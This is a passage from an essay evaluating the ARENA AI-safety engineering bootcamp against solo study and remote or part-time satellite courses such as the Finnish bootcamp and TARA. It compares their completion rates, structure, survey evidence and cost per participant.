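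A former participant and TA replied that people don't need to finish whole notebooks. They had seen only two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant, but could later help others with the rest after skimming them. They recommended ARBOx over ARENA for this reason. The second ARBOx course spent a week on neural networks, transformers and interpretability, then two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. In their view, it gives people much of ARENA's value in 40% of the time.

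Lester, an ARBOx organiser, agreed that many participants get more than 40% of the value, but thought most people with five weeks free would learn more from ARENA. Of 19 people surveyed after the second ARBOx, 14 were happy with its length and five wanted a longer course.

Lester also thought that much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from studying the notebooks alone. These benefits probably don't double when the course is twice as long. If so, spending two weeks with a cohort and then studying alone, as deco did, could provide much of what people go to London for.

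Another former ARENA participant, who has since completed the MATS mentoring programme, thought most of the really valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises had not made them much better at research. They most valued the confidence to do research, the validation of getting in, and the people they met. This differs from the 8.0 survey, in which skills were the most common answer. Participants answer that survey on the last day, before most of them have had much chance to use the skills in research, so the later view deserves some weight, although it is only one person's experience.

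### Who writes these accounts

ARENA chose the participants' quotations in its reports and grouped them under headings such as "Immediate access to TAs". Almost all of them are positive. ARENA mostly describes complaints in its own words. For example, it reports that people disagreed about pair programming but doesn't quote anyone who disliked it. Most of the people quoted hadn't tried the course alone, including the participant who doubted they would have learned even 10% that way.

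The solo accounts are skewed in a different way. They come mostly from people who got fairly far, because those who stop after three days rarely post. The 5.0 participant's bad week at home is on record only because they later got a place in London.

After round 7.0, ARENA said it intended to add user accounts and progress trackers to its website. These could show how far people studying alone get and where they stop, and ARENA could then ask some of them why they stopped.

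## The same exercises in remote and part-time groups

Other organisations have taught ARENA's exercises to groups that meet online or only at weekends. ARENA calls these courses satellites, and it once planned a remote version of its own. Each of these courses keeps some parts of the London bootcamp and drops others, so comparing them gives some idea of which parts a learner could do without. The comparison is rough because the courses also differ in whom they accept and how much material they cover.

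### ARENA's virtual programme

When ARENA invited applications for round 3.0 in January 2024, it announced a virtual programme for 20 to 40 people alongside a group of 10 to 15 in London. The virtual programme would run full-time on BlueDot Impact's platform. Each day would start with a lecture of 15 to 60 minutes, followed by the exercises. ARENA strongly encouraged online pair programming and offered to support it. At the end of each day, participants would hand in their code and could ask for feedback on particular parts.

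ARENA expected people at home to work more slowly than the London group. It planned to mark which exercises were essential and to keep most sets independent so that someone who missed a day could still carry on. It provided computing power in London, but virtual participants would have to find their own or use Colab, and ARENA would refund the paid version. Anyone near LISA could visit briefly.

ARENA doesn't mention the virtual programme in its reports on later rounds, so it is unclear how many people joined or finished, or whether it went ahead as planned. ARENA says round 3.0 had 11 people, which would fit a count of the London group alone. Rounds 4.0 to 8.0 took place in person.

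### Five weeks online and one together

*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, which ran in the summer of 2025 with five weeks of remote study and a final week of projects in Finland. The organisers were Vili, a doctoral student in mathematics who had just attended ARENA 5.0, and Dmitrii, a computer science undergraduate. They taught the exercises remotely because they had little time or money, although some people they consulted were sceptical. They think ARENA's exercises suit remote study because the answers are definite, while open-ended projects benefit much more from having everyone in one place.

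About 80 people applied. The organisers offered places to 13, who all accepted, and the final cohort was 12. Roughly half studied full-time and covered all the material. The others studied part-time, and Vili helped each of them choose the most useful parts. Vili was also available for three to four hours a day in Gather Town, a virtual office where people can easily start a conversation.

Participants pair programmed only a few times, although the organisers offered to match them up. Some lived in time zones 16 hours apart, and they went through the material at different speeds. They also barely knew each other, because the organisers had left out regular social events, thinking that nobody would want more screen time after eight hours of study. Coffee chats started about halfway through but soon stopped. A remote group in one country, with a fixed timetable and social events from the first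 week, might do better.

Participants still gave the course 9 out of 10, and their self-ratings rose on every measure. The organisers had aimed for no more than one in three people to drop out, and 8% did, or about one person. By the time the organisers wrote, roughly half of the 12 participants were working in AI safety, some of them part-time. But the organisers had looked for people who had already done a large project on their own, and they describe the participants as very independent. People like this may need a partner less than most learners.

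Vili's check-ins may have mattered more than help with the exercises, since participants already got a lot of help from language models. Several participants were very stressed but relaxed after a short talk. Sometimes Vili and a participant agreed to drop part of the workload, which the organisers thought was much better than the participant quitting. A solo learner can also skip an exercise, but has nobody to reassure them that this is fine.

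Participants sometimes got lost in the notebooks, so Vili also wrote a guide explaining why each part of the course was worth studying and which mistakes to avoid. After each chapter, participants had a day to catch up, read about wider questions in AI safety and discuss them in small groups. They liked the readings more than the discussions, which had no facilitator.

For the final week, the organisers borrowed a classroom at Aalto University and were there from nine to five. Only three pairs formed for the projects, and some participants said afterwards they would have preferred to work with someone.

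### Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) brings learners together in person with a remote teacher. It is meant for people who can't leave their job, studies or family to go abroad. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, participants committed to 14 full Saturdays and to studying on their own during the week.

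TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants, without interviews. Saturday sessions ran from 9:30 to 5:00 and started with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked in pairs, with a new partner from their own city each week, and a TA, Dan Wilhelm, was available online. Outside these sessions, they studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week, except during the last three weeks, which were for projects.

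TARA's participants spent nearly 11 hours a week, including breaks, on about one day of the London course. They had more time to absorb the material, but covered less of it. TARA left out reinforcement learning, which several participants would have liked to cover, and estimated that the whole ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks at this pace. Of the 19 participants who finished, seven thought 14 weeks was the right length, seven found it a little long and five a little short.

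Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, which required attending at least 10 of the 14 sessions and presenting a project. Participants had a small financial incentive to finish, because TARA took a deposit of A$150 from each person and returned A$165 to those who did.

TARA asked these 19 people how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine put their chances at 30% or lower. If their estimates are right, about eight of the 19 would have finished alone. ARENA's estimates of how long solo study takes don't account for people giving up.

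That comparison probably makes the group look more effective than it was, because the question was about ARENA's curriculum and these people had finished a shorter course. Their answers are also guesses, like the estimates from London. Even so, these answers from a course that met only once a week support what people in London say about structure and motivation.

Pairing caused some of the same problems as in London. TARA changed the pairs weekly so that people would meet more of the group and see different ways of learning. But some participants felt held back when their partner had a different skill level, and not everyone was fully engaged.

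By the time TARA wrote its report, one participant had accepted an offer from a research programme and three had found part-time jobs in AI safety through their projects. In 2026, TARA reported that 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked from 2025 had obtained a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. If all 15 came from the first cohort, TARA had no information on the other four, so the true share of the 19 would be between 47% and 68%.

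This follow-up is more useful than ARENA's job counts from the last day of the course. But a fellowship may be another training programme, and TARA doesn't have figures for similar people who didn't take the course.

TARA opened another round across the Asia-Pacific region from March to June 2026. For the round after that, it was considering 12 cities, including Tokyo, Manila, Delhi and Auckland, and planned to choose among them based on the number and quality of applicants.

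In 2024, people at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, formed a study group to do ARENA's exercises. In the group's guide, zachlipp reports that by the second week everyone using Colab was paying $10 a month for the Pro version, because the free version stopped whenever their laptop went to sleep. The guide covers only the technical setup, so it doesn't show how many people finished.

### How many people finish

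| | London (round 8.0) | Finnish bootcamp | TARA (first cohort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 weeks, full-time | 6 weeks, full-time or part-time | 14 weeks, part-time |
| In person | Every weekday | Final week | Saturdays |
| TA | In the room | Online, 3–4 hours a day | Online |
| Pair programming | Most days | Rarely | Weekly |
| Material | Four subjects and a project | All or a chosen part, and a project | No reinforcement learning; a project |
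| Dropped out | 1 of 27 (4%) | 8% | 2 of 21 (10%) |

Nearly everyone in each of the three courses finished, although only the London cohort was together every day. The groups were so small that one or two people account for the differences in completion rates. The requirements for finishing also differed. A part-time learner in the Finnish course could finish after covering much less material than someone in London, and a TARA participant could miss four Saturdays and still finish.

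Daily contact doesn't seem necessary to keep carefully chosen people from dropping out. All three courses had a timetable, a project to present and organisers who would notice if someone disappeared. A solo learner usually has none of these, but could arrange them with a few friends.

### Experiments in other courses

*The Effectiveness of Pair Programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 18 studies comparing pair and solo programming in other settings. Pairs finished sooner and produced slightly better work on average, but used more combined working time. They were faster mainly on simple tasks and did better work mainly on complex ones. This fits the accounts of partners helping each other past obstacles in ARENA's exercises. However, the analysis was about the programs people wrote, and a learner can help produce a good program without being able to write it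 alone later.

In *A Randomized Assessment of Online Learning*, Alpert, Couch and Harmon (2016) randomly assigned introductory economics students to a classroom course, an online course, or a mix of the two with less classroom time. The online group scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than the classroom group, but the mixed group's scores were not significantly different from the classroom group's. The mixed group's result is encouraging for courses like TARA, which also combine time together with study at home. ARENA's learners, though, are mostly keen programmers doing practical exercises, and may cope better online than introductory economics students.

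### Cost per participant

Most of ARENA's known funding comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2024, it recommended a grant of £245,895. If that grant paid for round 4.0 alone, it came to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. Open Philanthropy's next recommended grant was £817,200. ARENA describes round 7.0 as part of its "2025 grant period", which probably also included 5.0 and 6.0. If the grant covered those three rounds, which had 84 participants (28 + 27 + 29), it came to about £9,700 each.

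Both figures are rough because ARENA may have spent part of the money on the website and exercises, which also benefit people who study at home, and may have had other income.

The other courses spent far less. The Finnish organisers list €3,500 for accommodation and €3,000 for food during the week together, €2,000 for computing and €800 for other expenses. That makes €9,300, or €775 for each of the 12 participants. The total leaves out travel support and the organisers' pay, which was small and came from a late grant.

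TARA's first cohort cost A$18,880, or A$899 (roughly £430) for each of the 21 people who started. That is about a seventeenth of the estimate for ARENA 4.0. In response to a comment, TARA said that its organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. It also had free rooms in both cities. TARA still thinks its model is 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships.

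Staff can add a lot to the cost of a cohort. For 2026, TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks, one teacher would cost about 80 × 13 × 14 = A$14,560, more than three-quarters of the cost of the whole first cohort. But one teacher can help a fairly large group. TARA calculated that each extra participant in the first cohort would have added only A$382 to the cost, until the group needed a second TA.

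Funders pay most of these costs. For a learner with a job, the larger difference is that attending in London can mean up to five weeks without pay, while TARA takes 14 Saturdays and a few hours during the week.

#### Is London worth the money?

A reader of the ARENA 4.0 report complained that they couldn't judge the course's cost-effectiveness without knowing how much it cost. They also objected to ARENA's description of the course as a comparatively cheap way to find out whether AI safety suits someone, because five weeks with all expenses paid seemed expensive compared with a hackathon, a short event where people try out a research project.

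ARENA replied that it was confident the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind. It cited its selective admissions, the number of people getting or seeking jobs in AI safety, and the low cost of each extra participant, since it pays no stipends. It added that a hackathon can introduce people to the field but can't replace four weeks of training.

The point about hackathons is reasonable, but the rest of the reply doesn't settle the question. ARENA didn't give the total cost, though another reader later supplied the figure for the 2024 grant. The low cost of an extra participant excludes the fixed cost of staff. Selection may also explain part of the good results. To justify its extra cost, the London course would have to benefit each participant much more than a course like TARA does, and neither organisation has measured these benefits in a way that allows a fair comparison.

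### ARENA's plans

After round 5.0, ARENA decided it could achieve more by helping satellite programmes and people studying alone than by making small improvements in London. Besides recording its lectures, it planned to publish walkthroughs of important exercises, write guidebooks for TAs elsewhere and let learners save their progress online. It also invited people to run a version of the course in the San Francisco Bay Area.

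ARENA repeated the aim after round 6.0 but listed fewer projects. It wanted to write material for a broader audience than the people it would accept in London, and to improve its online platform. The new website launched in early 2026. ARENA didn't mention the lecture recordings or the TA guidebooks again in its plans after 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0, although both would help groups that can't find an experienced teacher.

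After round 8.0, ARENA put more emphasis on teaching in person. It cited structure and motivation as a key reason to expand soon, but gave no details and planned about the same number of places for the ninth round.

The Finnish bootcamp and TARA weaken this argument for expanding in London, since both seem to have provided enough structure for nearly everyone to finish. Meeting researchers every day is harder to reproduce outside London. Satellites also need people who know the material, which London can help provide. TARA asks its teachers to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum. Vili was still at ARENA 5.0 when the Finnish organisers decided to go ahead, and their course started 17 days after ARENA 5.0 ended.
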